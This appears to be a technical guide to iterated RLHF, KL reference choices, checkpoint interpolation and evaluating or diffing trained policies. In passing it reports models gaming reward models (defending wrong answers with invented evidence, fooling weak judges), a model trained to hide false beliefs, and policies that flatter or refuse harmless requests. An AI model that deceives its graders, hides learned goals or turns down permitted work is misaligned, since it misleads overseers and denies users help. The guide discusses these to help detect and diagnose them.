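If the current policy is four times as likely as the SFT model to write one answer and half as likely to write the other, the comparison counts double. This reweighting needs no new labels, and it produced better policies than standard PPO on Reddit summaries and on a chatbot task. It becomes harder as the policy drifts from the SFT model. At a KL distance of 10 nats, the policy's answers are about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the SFT model, as a geometric average. The old data will contain very few answers like these, and those few will dominate the training, so the team needs new comparisons.

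Before training a new reward model, the team can also use the first new comparisons to check how often the old one predicts people's choices. If it is about as accurate as it was on held-out comparisons from the previous round, there is little for another round to correct. A drop in accuracy may mean that the old reward model is out of date, but it may also mean that the better policy's answers are closer to each other in quality, which makes choices between them harder to predict.

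### The steps of a round

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set out the loop as an algorithm. With people as the judges, one round goes as follows:

1. Sample two answers to each prompt from the latest policy. In the first round, this is the SFT model.
2. Ask people to choose the better answer in each pair.
3. Choose the training data for the reward model: the new comparisons alone, or old and new together.
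4. Train a new reward model, starting from the same checkpoint as in every other round.
5. Use this reward model alone, or combine it with those from earlier rounds.
6. Choose where PPO starts: from the SFT model, the latest policy or a mixture of the two.
7. Run PPO. The result is the latest policy for the next round.

After step 4, the team should rescale the new reward model's scores to the same variance as before, so that a given β sets a similar trade-off between reward and the KL penalty in each round.

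Anthropic repeated the fine-tuning over several rounds in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The paper reports that data from the updated models contained many more high-scoring answers than the original data, which should help a reward model learn finer distinctions among good answers. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the resulting models to models trained only on the original data. One concern in the paper is that RLHF tends to reduce the policy's entropy, so later rounds may collect less varied answers.

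Meta's Llama 2 followed in 2023. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) cites both projects as evidence that repeated rounds significantly improve a model. Both projects used PPO. Neither company fully released its data and training details, so outsiders could not tell which choices in the loop mattered.

### A controlled test over four rounds

Wolf and colleagues compared the choices directly. Their policy was a 410-million-parameter Pythia model, first trained with SFT on AlpacaFarm, a public set of instructions. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model labeled answers to 1,000 instructions in place of people. The proxy reward models had 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some experiments. The researchers ran PPO for 6,000 steps per round at β = 0.0001 and, every 300 steps, scored the policy on 2,000 new instructions. They ran four rounds with eight random seeds per method, except for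 one method that had four.

After a single round, the gold reward collapsed once the KL distance passed about 200 nats and fell below zero. The penalty could do little to prevent this, since at β = 0.0001 a drift of 200 nats subtracts only 0.02 from the reward. The table compares the options after four rounds.

| Choice | Option | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | All rounds together | Best gold reward, especially between 50 and 200 nats |
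| | A sample from every round, the same size as one round | Slightly better than the latest round alone |
| | Latest round only | Much better than stopping after one round |
| Reward model | Latest only, mean score of all rounds' models, or average of their weights | Similar to one another |
| | Lowest score from any round's model | Close to the best method, but only with 160 million parameters |
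| Starting policy | SFT model | Best and most stable |
| | Interpolation between the last round's start and end | Improved every round on average, but some seeds never recovered |
| | Latest policy | Overoptimized again in round 2 and did not recover |

Pooling the comparisons from all rounds gave the reward model 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round, compared with 1,000 for the other two options. The extra data probably explains much of the advantage, since Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance. But it can't fully explain the improvement over one round. With only the latest comparisons, the fourth reward model had no more data than the first, yet its policy did not collapse at high KL distances. The difference was that its comparisons came from a policy that had already drifted. This method was run with four seeds, so the size of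 the improvement is less certain than its direction.

Pooling probably also helps when PPO restarts from the SFT model. The policy first produces answers like the SFT model's and later ones like the previous policy's, so the reward model has to be accurate on both.

Combining reward models was less useful than combining data. Taking the mean score over the rounds' models gave no significant gain over the latest model alone, and it required running up to four reward models during PPO. Averaging their weights meant running only one model, but it made a difference only at moderate KL distances. Using larger reward models most helped the methods that took the mean or the lowest score, and both approached the results of pooled data by the fourth round. Unlike the ensemble members of Coste and colleagues, which all learned from the same comparisons, each model here learned from a different round,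 so an early one may be scoring answers far outside its training data.

Whether the runs improved steadily or failed depended on the policy each round started from. Runs that continued from the latest policy kept its faults. That policy's entropy had also fallen, which left PPO with less variety to learn from, and the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Runs that used the same sampled data but restarted from the SFT model improved in every round.

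Restarting discards the previous round's PPO training, so each round has to repeat it. Wolf and colleagues think this limits how far the policy can eventually improve. This is plausible, but none of their alternatives did better within four rounds. Interpolation improved with the larger reward model, and they expect it might catch up with more rounds. A higher β might also narrow the difference, because the policies would carry over less damage, but the study did not vary β.

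Even with the best choices, repeating the fine-tuning did not remove overoptimization. The gap between the average proxy and gold rewards narrowed each round, but most methods gained little after the third. The averages also partly hid a difference between the full distributions of proxy and gold scores. After both were rescaled to the same mean and variance, they moved apart again at high KL distances in every round.

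No theorem guarantees that the rounds will converge. Repeated retraining converges quickly to a stable model if, among other conditions, a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data it later receives. Wolf and colleagues point out that PPO generally breaks this condition, since a small change in the reward model can produce a very different policy. At β = 0.0001, changing the difference between two answers' rewards by only 0.1 changes the ideal policy's odds of giving one answer rather than the other by a factor of e^1000.

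### What the KL penalty measures when the reference changes

The starting policy and the reference model are separate choices. PPO can start from the latest policy and still measure drift from the SFT model. Many projects instead reset the reference model to each round's starting policy. The logged KL then covers only that round, so the policy can drift far from the SFT model over several rounds even if the KL in each round is small.

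The three-answer example from the first section shows the effect. The SFT model gives answers of 50, 150 and 300 tokens with probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. Suppose a team runs four rounds at β = 1 with the same rewards. Each round reaches the ideal policy, which becomes the reference model for the next round.

| Round | Probability of 50 / 150 / 300 tokens | Mean length (tokens) | KL distance from the round's start (nats) | KL distance from the SFT model (nats) |
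|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 / 0.39 / 0.21 | 142 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.13 / 0.35 / 0.52 | 214 | 0.28 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 0.03 / 0.19 / 0.78 | 264 | 0.16 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 0.004 / 0.08 / 0.91 | 286 | 0.07 | 2.5 |

The total drift has grown tenfold, and the average answer is more than three times as long as the SFT model's 87.5 tokens, even though training appears to be settling down in the fourth column. The KL distances for the individual rounds add up to 0.76 nats, less than a third of the true total of 2.5. KL distances are not additive, and successive moves in the same direction produce a total larger than their sum.

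The fourth policy is also exactly the one that a single round at β = 0.25 would produce. Each reset multiplies the previous policy by another factor of exp(r/β), so after k rounds with reward models r_1 to r_k, the ideal policy is

π_k(y) ∝ π_SFT(y) × exp( [r_1(y) + … + r_k(y)] / β )

With the same rewards every time, k rounds at β amount to one round at β/k.

The formula also shows why old reward-model errors persist. Suppose the first reward model scored a padded answer 2 points too high and every later one scores it correctly. The extra 2 points stay in the sum unless a later reward model happens to score the answer 2 points too low. If every round instead uses the SFT model as its reference, the ideal policy of round k depends only on r_k, so the old error disappears. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) describes the same problem in repeated rounds of DPO, where a policy distorted by noisy preferences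 becomes the next round's reference and passes on the distortion, which later rounds can amplify.

A team that resets the reference model should keep the SFT model and log the policy's distance from both models. Measuring the distance from the SFT model takes only an extra pass of that model over answers the policy has already written, and doing this at each saved checkpoint is enough.

### Moving the reference on purpose

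Some teams deliberately reset the reference model so that the KL penalty doesn't hold back a long run. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with GRPO at β = 0.0001 in eight consecutive runs. It reset the reference model and the optimizer when validation scores fell or stopped rising, or when the KL distance suddenly jumped.

When the team extended the first run, scores on competitive programming problems dropped sharply. After the team reset the reference model and the optimizer, a second run with the same settings continued to improve. This is the clearest evidence for resets in *Scaling Up RL*, because several later runs also changed the training data, the reward or the number of answers per prompt. Because the optimizer was reset too, the new reference model may not explain all of the improvement. Resets also did not prevent other faults. In the third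 run, answers suddenly became longer because the model repeated itself and failed to stop, and the team then added a penalty for answers that did not end properly.

Most of the rewards in that recipe came from verifiers, which do not become less accurate as the policy changes. With a learned reward model, resetting the reference lets the policy move further from the reward model's training data. A reset is safer if the team first trains a new reward model on the current policy's answers.

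A gentler option is to penalize drift from both the SFT model and the current policy. He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, give the first penalty a weight of α and the second a weight of 1 − α. They prove that the two together equal a single penalty measured from an interpolated reference model:

π_ref(y) ∝ π_SFT(y)^α × π_t(y)^(1 − α)

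where π_t is the current policy. With α = 0.5, an answer to which the SFT model gives probability 0.05 and the current policy 0.45 gets √(0.05 × 0.45) = 0.15, before rescaling.

The reference moves with the policy, but the SFT model keeps pulling it back. If the ideal update repeats with the same reward model until the policy stops changing, the result is

π(y) ∝ π_SFT(y) × exp( r(y) / (αβ) )

This is the ideal policy for standard RLHF with a KL coefficient of αβ. For example, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, training moves toward the same target as standard RLHF at β = 0.05, but in smaller steps. Total drift is therefore limited unless α = 0.

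He and colleagues tested the idea in PPO on Anthropic's helpfulness data, with a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model as judge:

| Method | Mean reward | Win rate against the initial model | Win rate against standard PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PPO | 9.07 | 80.9% | – |
| Two penalties, no clipping | 9.52 | 88.4% | 58.5% |
| Two penalties and clipping | 9.58 | 90.4% | 60.4% |

Part of the improvement might come from a weaker pull toward the SFT model, which a lower β would also provide. The researchers' comparison at equal KL distances is better evidence. Both new versions still received more reward than standard PPO in that comparison, and their lead widened as the KL distance grew. The comparison used the proxy reward, so it does not show whether quality at a given KL distance also improved.

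The reference model can also be a moving average of the policy's own weights. In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) start with the SFT model as the reference and move it 1% of the way toward the current policy after every training step, so the penalty gradually allows the policy to move further from the SFT model. They trained Gemma 7B with a form of REINFORCE, a simpler relative of PPO. With the SFT model as a fixed reference, the reward levelled off at about −0.62 for β = 0.1 and −0.46 for β = 0.01. With no penalty, the KL distance reached 200 nats within about 1,000 steps. The moving average at β = 0.1 avoided both the early plateau and the rapid drift, and reached higher rewards than either run with a fixed reference. These are again proxy rewards, and a reference that always follows the policy sets no limit on total drift. *WARP* reduces the drift after training by moving the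 weights part of the way back.

### Interpolating between checkpoints

To undo part of a round, a team can mix the weights of the policy from before and after it:

θ = (1 − η) × θ_before + η × θ_after

Setting η = 0 gives the old policy and η = 1 the new one. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model tend to lie in the same region of low loss, so the models on a straight line between them usually work too, even though a neural network is far from linear. The mixture is a single model of normal size, so it does not slow down decoding the way mixing two models' logits does. Making a mixture requires no training, so the team can build several with different values of η and test each one.

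Moving the weights part of the way back toward their starting point often reduces the KL distance by a larger share than the reward gain. For small changes in the weights, the KL distance grows roughly with the square of the distance moved and the reward roughly in proportion to it, so going halfway back would keep about half the reward gain and only about a quarter of the KL distance. Ramé and colleagues found the same tendency in Gemma. At equal KL distances, their interpolated models also earned more reward than checkpoints from the training runs, so a long run followed by interpolation did better than stopping the run early.

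Their full method makes this a step in a repeated loop:

1. Train two policies from the same start, each with its own moving-average reference. The runs differ only in the order of the prompts.
2. Merge the two changes in weights.
3. Interpolate between the starting weights and the merged ones at η = 0.3, and start the next round from the result.

The two runs change the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, so a plain average of the changes is only about 0.71 times as long as either one, which pulls the merged policy back toward the start. *WARP* merges the runs with spherical interpolation, which keeps the full length. This gave higher rewards than plain averaging, at a slightly larger KL distance.

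In side-by-side comparisons with Mixtral 8x7B, where 0.5 means "slightly better" and 1 means "better", a single run with the moving-average reference scored 0.07. The first three rounds of *WARP* scored 0.13, 0.16 and 0.18, and the fourth and fifth scored 0.16 and 0.17. Results levelled off similarly in Wolf and colleagues' study, although *WARP* kept one reward model throughout and so could not correct that model's errors. *WARP* also required much more computation, with 66,000 training steps across the five rounds of paired runs, compared with 9,000 for one standard run.

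Interpolation can also combine policies trained on different rewards. Training on a weighted sum of rewards takes another PPO run for each balance the team wants to try. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) instead train one policy per reward from the same initial model and average the policies' parameters. With two rewards, two runs are enough to try any balance, and the team can choose one after training by testing different mixtures.

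They tried this with PPO on LLaMA 7B, using one reward for how complete a summary was and another for how factual it was. A mixture of the two policies scored higher on both rewards than a straight line between the policies' scores would predict. They also compared the mixtures with models trained separately on weighted sums of the rewards, measuring each set's distance from an ideal point. On news articles, the distance was 0.367 for the mixtures and 0.340 for the separately trained models. On Reddit posts, it was 1.176 for the mixtures and 1.186 for the separately trained models. The mixtures therefore nearly matched the method that needs more compute. The scores came from the same reward models used to train the policies, and a mixture can inherit a reward model's faults.

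Interpolation preserves some skills less well. *CFA* (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter vision-language model to navigate, then tried nine mixtures of its weights with the original model's. On navigation, interpolation scored more than 15 points below the 86.95% accuracy of the paper's own method, which limits changes to the model's internal representations during training. The comparison may favor that method, but it is still a good reason to test the target skill at every η and not just the average reward.

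Interpolation also needs at least one of the two policies to be sound. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the seeds that never recovered had already overoptimized badly in an early round, and each later round started from a mixture that still carried the damage. A team should therefore keep the SFT model and the starting checkpoint of every round, so it can interpolate back toward a policy from before the problem appeared.

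## Testing how the trained model behaves

After a β sweep, a change of reward model and several rounds of training, a team may have dozens of checkpoints, and the best of them usually differ only slightly. The team can't use the proxy reward to choose between them, because PPO trained every policy to raise it. The team needs comparisons that measure quality without rewarding length, and a way to find changes in behavior that no existing test covers.

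### A protocol for comparing checkpoints

1. Set aside prompts that neither PPO nor the reward model saw in training, and choose them to resemble real use.
2. Generate answers from every checkpoint with the same system prompt, temperature and token limit. The limit should be high enough that few answers reach it, because cutting answers off hides growth in length.
3. Train at least three random seeds for each value of β or each reward model.
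4. Have the judge compare each checkpoint's answers with the reference model's answers to the same prompts, in both orders, since some judges favour whichever answer comes first.
5. Report the KL distance and the mean length beside every score. Estimate the KL distance from answers sampled at the training temperature, even if the quality test uses another.
6. Before looking at any results, decide how large a difference would matter.

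Using the same prompts for every checkpoint allows a paired analysis. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on each question, then averaging the differences. Some prompts are hard for every checkpoint, and subtraction removes that shared difficulty from the noise. The paper also recommends sampling several answers to each question, but advises against changing the temperature just to reduce the variance.

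The prompt should remain the unit of analysis, because several answers to one prompt are not independent evidence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore estimates uncertainty by resampling whole questions. It cites a finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small, which would make the correct standard errors 1.7 to 2.5 times the reported ones.

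The same paper uses a null test, which compares two samples from one model. A team can run this test on two sets of answers from the reference model. If the win rate isn't close to 50%, something in the pipeline is wrong. To show that two checkpoints are equally good, the team can use an equivalence test, which requires the whole confidence interval for the win rate to lie within a margin fixed in advance, such as 48% to 52%. Failing to find a difference is much weaker evidence, because a small test misses most differences.

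### How many prompts a comparison needs

Suppose a checkpoint truly beats the reference model on 52% of prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, the number of prompts must be about

n = [1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))]² / (p − 0.5)²

where p is the true win rate. For p = 0.52 this gives about 4,900 prompts. The requirement falls quickly as the difference grows:

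| True win rate | Prompts needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |

With 500 prompts, an observed win rate of 52% has a 95% confidence interval from about 48% to 56%, so the checkpoint could be slightly worse than the model it was compared with or clearly better.

Judge errors further increase the number of prompts needed. If the judge picks the wrong answer at random on 20% of prompts, a true win rate of 52% appears as 51.2%, and detecting it takes about 13,600 prompts.

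Comparing two checkpoints through their separate win rates against the reference model is also less efficient. Distinguishing a 52% win rate from a 50% one this way takes about 9,800 prompts if the two sets of results are independent, or 4,900 if their correlation is 0.5. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, calculates these sample sizes and accounts for items that are hard for both models.

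A sweep also involves many comparisons. Four checkpoints make six pairs, and six independent tests at the 5% level would have a 26% chance of at least one false alarm. The library can apply Holm's correction, which requires the smallest of the six p-values to be below 0.05/6 (0.0083), the next smallest below 0.05/5, and so on.

Evaluating on more prompts does not reduce the variation between training runs. If three seeds at one β have win rates of 52%, 55% and 58%, their mean has a standard error of about 1.7 points even with unlimited prompts. Supporting a claim about β therefore requires training with more seeds. More prompts are enough when the goal is only to choose which finished checkpoint to release.

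### Judging quality without rewarding length

The most direct way to control for length is to compare answers of similar length. A team can sample several answers per prompt from each checkpoint, pair those whose lengths differ by less than 10%, and have the judge compare only these pairs. The non-length reward gain uses the same idea, but with reward scores instead of a judge's choices. This method works poorly when one policy nearly always writes longer answers, because few pairs remain and they may come from unusual prompts.

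A regression can use all the answers instead. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied one to AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo judges a model's answers against a baseline model's. They model the log odds that the judge prefers the tested model's answer as

(θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(Δ/s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x

The θ terms represent the quality of the tested model m and the baseline b. In the length term, Δ is the tested answer's length minus the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ is the strength of the judge's length preference. The tanh function levels off, so a very large difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The last term adjusts for the difficulty γ_x of each instruction. Setting the length term to zero in the fitted model and averaging the predicted win probabilities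 gives an estimate of what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long.

Here is an invented example, without the difficulty term. On half the prompts, a policy's answers are as long as the reference model's, and it wins 55% of the time. On the other half, its answers are 200 tokens longer, and it wins 73% of the time. The raw win rate is 64%. The standard deviation of the length differences is 100 tokens, so Δ/s is 0 on the first half and 2 on the second. A quality difference of 0.2 and φ = 0.8 fit both results:

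- Equal length: log odds of 0.2, or 55%.
- 200 tokens longer: log odds of 0.2 + 0.8 × tanh(2) = 0.97, or 73%.

Removing the length term leaves log odds of 0.2 on every prompt, so the length-controlled win rate is 55%.

To test the method, Dubois and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4 to answer either concisely or in as much detail as possible. Its raw win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while the length-controlled rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, length control also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' votes, from 0.94 to 0.98.

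The regression needs some variation in length. If every answer in the example were about 200 tokens longer, no calculation could show how much of a 73% win rate came from length and how much from better quality. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check for this problem, and suggests prompting the model for shorter or longer answers to create the variation. The problem matters for PPO because it can lengthen nearly all of a policy's answers.

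Even with enough variation, the length control is incomplete. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, researchers at Meta and New York University trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to obey word limits, then scaled the limits up and down and scored its answers on AlpacaEval. The model's length-controlled win rate moved between 23% and 29% when only the requested length changed. Part of this may reflect a real change in quality, since a word limit changes what an answer contains as well as its length. But many changes in β move the win rate by less than six points, so checkpoints with very different mean lengths remain hard to compare.

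The same researchers propose putting a word limit in every prompt. In their version of AlpacaEval, the limit is the length of the shortest answer from three strong models. An answer over the limit loses automatically, and the judge compares the rest without seeing the limit. This removes the advantage of writing more, but it also tests whether a model obeys limits. One version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded them on 49% of prompts. If a policy never learned to follow length instructions, its score would be a poor measure of the quality of its ordinary answers.

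These invented results show why the KL distance, length and both win rates belong together:

| Checkpoint | KL distance (nats) | Mean length (tokens) | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 180 | 50% | 50% |
| β = 0.1 | 4 | 195 | 56% | 55% |
| β = 0.02 | 16 | 290 | 63% | 55% |

β = 0.02 does better on raw win rate, but the other columns suggest that its extra 12 nats of drift mainly made answers longer. β = 0.1 is therefore the safer choice unless users want the extra detail.

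### Choosing the judge

PPO pushes the policy toward answers that the training reward model overrates, so a different model should judge the policy's answers. The judge should be trained on different data, like the gold reward model in a β sweep, and preferably initialized from a different model.

A second reward model or classifier can score every checkpoint quickly, but it often relies on surface features. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments in which reward models gave the same answer a higher score when it stated higher confidence. They also cite an audit of the reward model they used. Of the 17 features tested, 10 raised an answer's score from the reward model but counted against it when a stronger language model judged it. These included triple spaces between words and a made-up quotation from an official. A classifier trained to detect one fault, such as toxic language, can miss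 every other fault.

General language models can follow detailed instructions about what to judge, but they too favour long answers, and often their own. Dubois and colleagues found that Mistral Large's answers won 45.5% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo's when Mistral Large was the judge, and 32.7% when GPT-4 Turbo was. All three judges they tried still ranked five models in the same order, but this is only mildly reassuring for a β sweep, where the candidates are much closer in quality.

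A model judge can also miss false claims that a policy has learned to make convincing. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment that rewarded a policy based on whether a weak model judged that its answers met a list of criteria. A panel of stronger models rejected 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end.

Human raters know best what they want from an answer, but they have limited time and often can't check the facts. Lamparth and colleagues cite studies in which people noticed fewer errors in assertive text and gave lower ratings to text that expressed uncertainty. In another study, RLHF taught models to defend wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, which raised human approval while accuracy barely changed.

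Classifiers, model judges and people can all favour long, confident answers, so agreement between them doesn't rule out a shared bias. As in a sweep, a model judge can compare all the checkpoints and people can compare only the best few, while a separate test measures factual accuracy. The team can also test the model judge with pairs in which one answer is a padded or falsely confident copy of the other.

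### Searching for changes nobody thought to test

All these tests measure something the team has chosen in advance, so a serious change can go undetected, as one did in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. Model diffing instead looks for any systematic difference between two models.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, used a language model to describe the differences. Both models under comparison answered the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The procedure then had four steps:

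1. Gemini 2.5 Flash read each pair of answers and listed the differences.
2. The code grouped similar descriptions, ignoring which model each one referred to.
3. Gemini summarized each group as a hypothesis, such as "provides short and concise answers".
4. The code assigned the hypothesis to the model that most of the descriptions named, and dropped the group if fewer than 65% agreed.

A judge then tested each hypothesis on 500 new prompts, without knowing which model it was supposed to describe. Frequency is the share of prompts on which the behaviour appeared, and accuracy is how often it was stronger in the predicted model when it did appear. Kempf and colleagues report the two separately because a combined score can hide an important difference. The predicted model's lead over the other, as a share of all prompts, is

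frequency × (2 × accuracy − 1)

This equals 0.1 both for a behaviour that appears on 10% of prompts, always in the model predicted to show it more, and for one that appears on every prompt but is stronger in that model only 55% of the time. The rare but reliable change may matter far more, for example if the behaviour is giving dangerous advice.

The method was tested on three pairs of models. In the first pair, one model was a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct further trained on risky financial advice. The method found that this copy gave harmful advice, with 100% accuracy but a frequency of only 3.4% (about 17 of the 500 prompts). It also found that the copy's answers were much shorter, which a direct count confirmed (68 tokens on average, compared with 496).

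The second pair was two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The method found undocumented formatting changes, and a count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%.

The method failed in the third test. One of the models, based on Gemma, had learned to assume that the user was female, but it never stated this assumption in its answers to the WildChat prompts. The method detected only side effects of the training, such as shorter answers and more factual errors.

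Another method, which compares the features that a separate model detects in the answers, was about as accurate. It tended to describe details of the text, such as the characters that make up a table, and it also missed the assumption about gender.

The choice of prompts therefore limits what this kind of search can find. If a behaviour never appears on 1,000 prompts, its true rate on similar prompts could be as high as 0.3%. A team should add prompts from its own application and from sensitive areas such as medicine. It should also read the answers that any important hypothesis is based on.

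### Ranking the tokens that rose most

Training may make a policy more likely to write something, but not likely enough for it to appear in a sample. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) look for such changes in the models' scores for the next token. They run the trained model and the original on the same ordinary text, without generating any. At each position, they subtract the original model's logits from the trained model's and record the 100 tokens with the largest increases. They then rank tokens by how often each appears in these lists. They recommend using 1,000 texts and the first 30 positions of each, which gives 30,000 lists.

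The method needs logits from both models, which must share a vocabulary. A PPO policy and its reference model do, and the code that calculates the KL penalty already produces their logits.

Kocher and colleagues first tested Diff Mining on small Qwen models that had learned false facts about baking cakes. To make the training harder to detect, they mixed in up to twice as much unrelated text. At every ratio, Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than an earlier method that uses the models' activations. An AI agent trying to identify the subject of the training also did better with Diff Mining's list of tokens.

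A harder test used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that had learned 52 false claims about what reward models prefer and was then trained to hide them. The top tokens were related to at least a third of the claims. For example, "chocolate" matched a claim that reward models favour recipes containing chocolate, even where it is inappropriate. The results again depended on the choice of text. Multilingual text produced many colour words, which matched a claim about answers in Spanish.

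Matching tokens to a known list of claims is easier than discovering the claims. An investigator who saw only "chocolate" would not know what the model had learned about it. The ranking can also exaggerate changes that users would never see. A token whose probability rises from one in a billion to one in ten million gains 4.6 in log-probability, while one that rises from 20% to 40% gains only 0.7.

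Some of the tokens may come from a harmless part of the training. When the cake-baking models trained on more general web text, pornographic words often rose in the ranking, and a team that replays pretraining data during PPO might see the same. A variant of the method can help separate such effects by grouping tokens that rise in the same contexts. For a model trained on both baking and programming, it put most of the baking words and most of the programming words in separate groups.

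When Kocher and colleagues compared a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with the original, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Perhaps". This suggests that the method can detect a change in style, such as more hedging, as well as a new subject, though they did not test it on a policy trained with PPO on a learned reward. The next step is to write prompts about the highest-ranked tokens and compare the two models' answers.

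### From a symptom to the next test

The team should also measure each symptom in the reference model, as with lost skills and variety. In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one under pushback about 65% of the time before any reinforcement learning, so a high rate after PPO would not have shown that PPO caused it.

One measure of a symptom may not be enough. Lamparth and colleagues analysed eight models' replies to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. They checked whether each reply endorsed the person's behaviour, and whether the model said the person was not at fault when asked separately for a verdict. The two measures agreed in only 72% of cases.

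A length penalty may cause refusals as well as overconfidence. Lamparth and colleagues cite another team's test of such a penalty in PPO. Quality still fell late in training, and the policy was overly cautious and refused some requests. That team did not test whether the policy would have refused as often without the penalty.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity: answers grow, but the length-controlled win rate does not | Length bias in the reward model | Correlate reward with length among several of the policy's answers to the same prompt |
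| Repetition: phrases recur, or answers run to the token limit | β too low for the length of the run, or a fault in how the code handles the end-of-text token | Plot the share of repeated phrases against KL distance, and count answers with no end-of-text token |
| Flattery: the policy praises poor work or gives up correct answers | Labels or user ratings that favour agreement | Push back on correct answers and count the reversals, then have the reward model score honest and flattering replies to the same prompt |
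| Hedging: more caveats without better accuracy | A reward that penalizes mistakes more than unhelpful answers | Compare stated confidence with accuracy on open-ended questions |
| Refusals: the policy turns down harmless requests | Too much weight on a harmlessness reward, or a length penalty that favours short refusals | Score a refusal and a useful answer to the same harmless prompts, with and without each part of the reward |

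## Measuring how the weights changed

Comparing answers shows how a policy's behavior changed. A team that has saved its checkpoints can also subtract one checkpoint's weights from another's, which requires no prompts or judge. But the results are easy to misread, because the same training run can appear to have changed most of the weights or hardly any, depending on how the researcher counts changes.

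### Four measurements on a small matrix

A model's weights form matrices, several in each layer, and researchers usually measure each matrix separately. Here is an invented matrix of four weights, before and after PPO:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.020 → 0.020 | −0.010 → −0.00994 |
| Row 2 | 0.004 → 0.00397 | 0.001 → 0.001008 |

Subtracting the old matrix W from the new one gives the update D, with entries 0, 0.00006, −0.00003 and 0.000008.

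The relative change is ‖D‖ / ‖W‖, where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Here it is 0.000068 / 0.0227, or 0.3%.

Cosine similarity treats the old and new matrices as two long lists of numbers and measures the angle between them, with 1 meaning the same direction. Here it is 0.999997. If the size of the matrix stays the same, a small change gives a cosine similarity of about 1 − ½ × (relative change)². The squaring makes changes look tiny, so a relative change of 2% still gives 0.9998. Cosine similarity also doesn't reflect rescaling, so multiplying every weight by 1.1 leaves it at exactly 1 even though the relative change is 10%.

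One of the four weights here is unchanged, or 25%. This share is often called the sparsity of the update. If we ignore changes of 0.00001 or less, the last weight also counts as unchanged, and the sparsity becomes 50%.

The rank of the update is the number of independent rows in D. If every row were a multiple of a single row, the rank would be 1. The rows here are (0, 0.00006) and (−0.00003, 0.000008), and neither is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2, the highest possible. An update can have a high rank even when few weights change. For example, a 4,000 × 4,000 update can have full rank with one changed weight per row, which is 0.025% of its entries.

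### Most weights looked untouched

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared public checkpoints from before and after training with seven methods, including PPO, GRPO and DPO. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning and preference training left 68.5% to 96% of weights unchanged, while SFT left only 6% to 15%. In the PPO model, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model for mathematics, 80.8% of weights were unchanged.

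The changes were spread across the layers, and nearly every matrix had a similar share of changed weights. The exception was the layer-normalization weights, which rescale activations between layers and almost never changed. In the four models tested, the average rank of the updates was above 99% of the maximum. This distinguishes the updates from those of LoRA, which have low rank by design, but it is weak evidence of anything more. Scattered changes nearly always have a high rank, and rounding errors alone would raise the rank of an update that was otherwise low-rank.

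The KL penalty had little effect on sparsity. In a GRPO experiment with Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, 69.8% of weights were unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. Sparsity seemed to depend instead on whether the training answers resembled those the model would already write. SFT on a model's own answers left 91% of weights unchanged in one case, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left about 7%.

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether the unchanged weights mattered for training. They recorded which weights had changed by the end of a run, then repeated the run from the same starting model on the same data, with the gradient set to zero for all the weights that had not changed. They did this with DPO and with PRIME, an online method that rewards individual reasoning steps.

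The retrained models did at least as well as the originals. The DPO model averaged 41.9 on five tests, compared with 40.3 for the original, and the PRIME model solved 72.2% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 69.8%. The retrained weights also ended up close to the original ones, with 94.0% matching within 0.00001 for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME.

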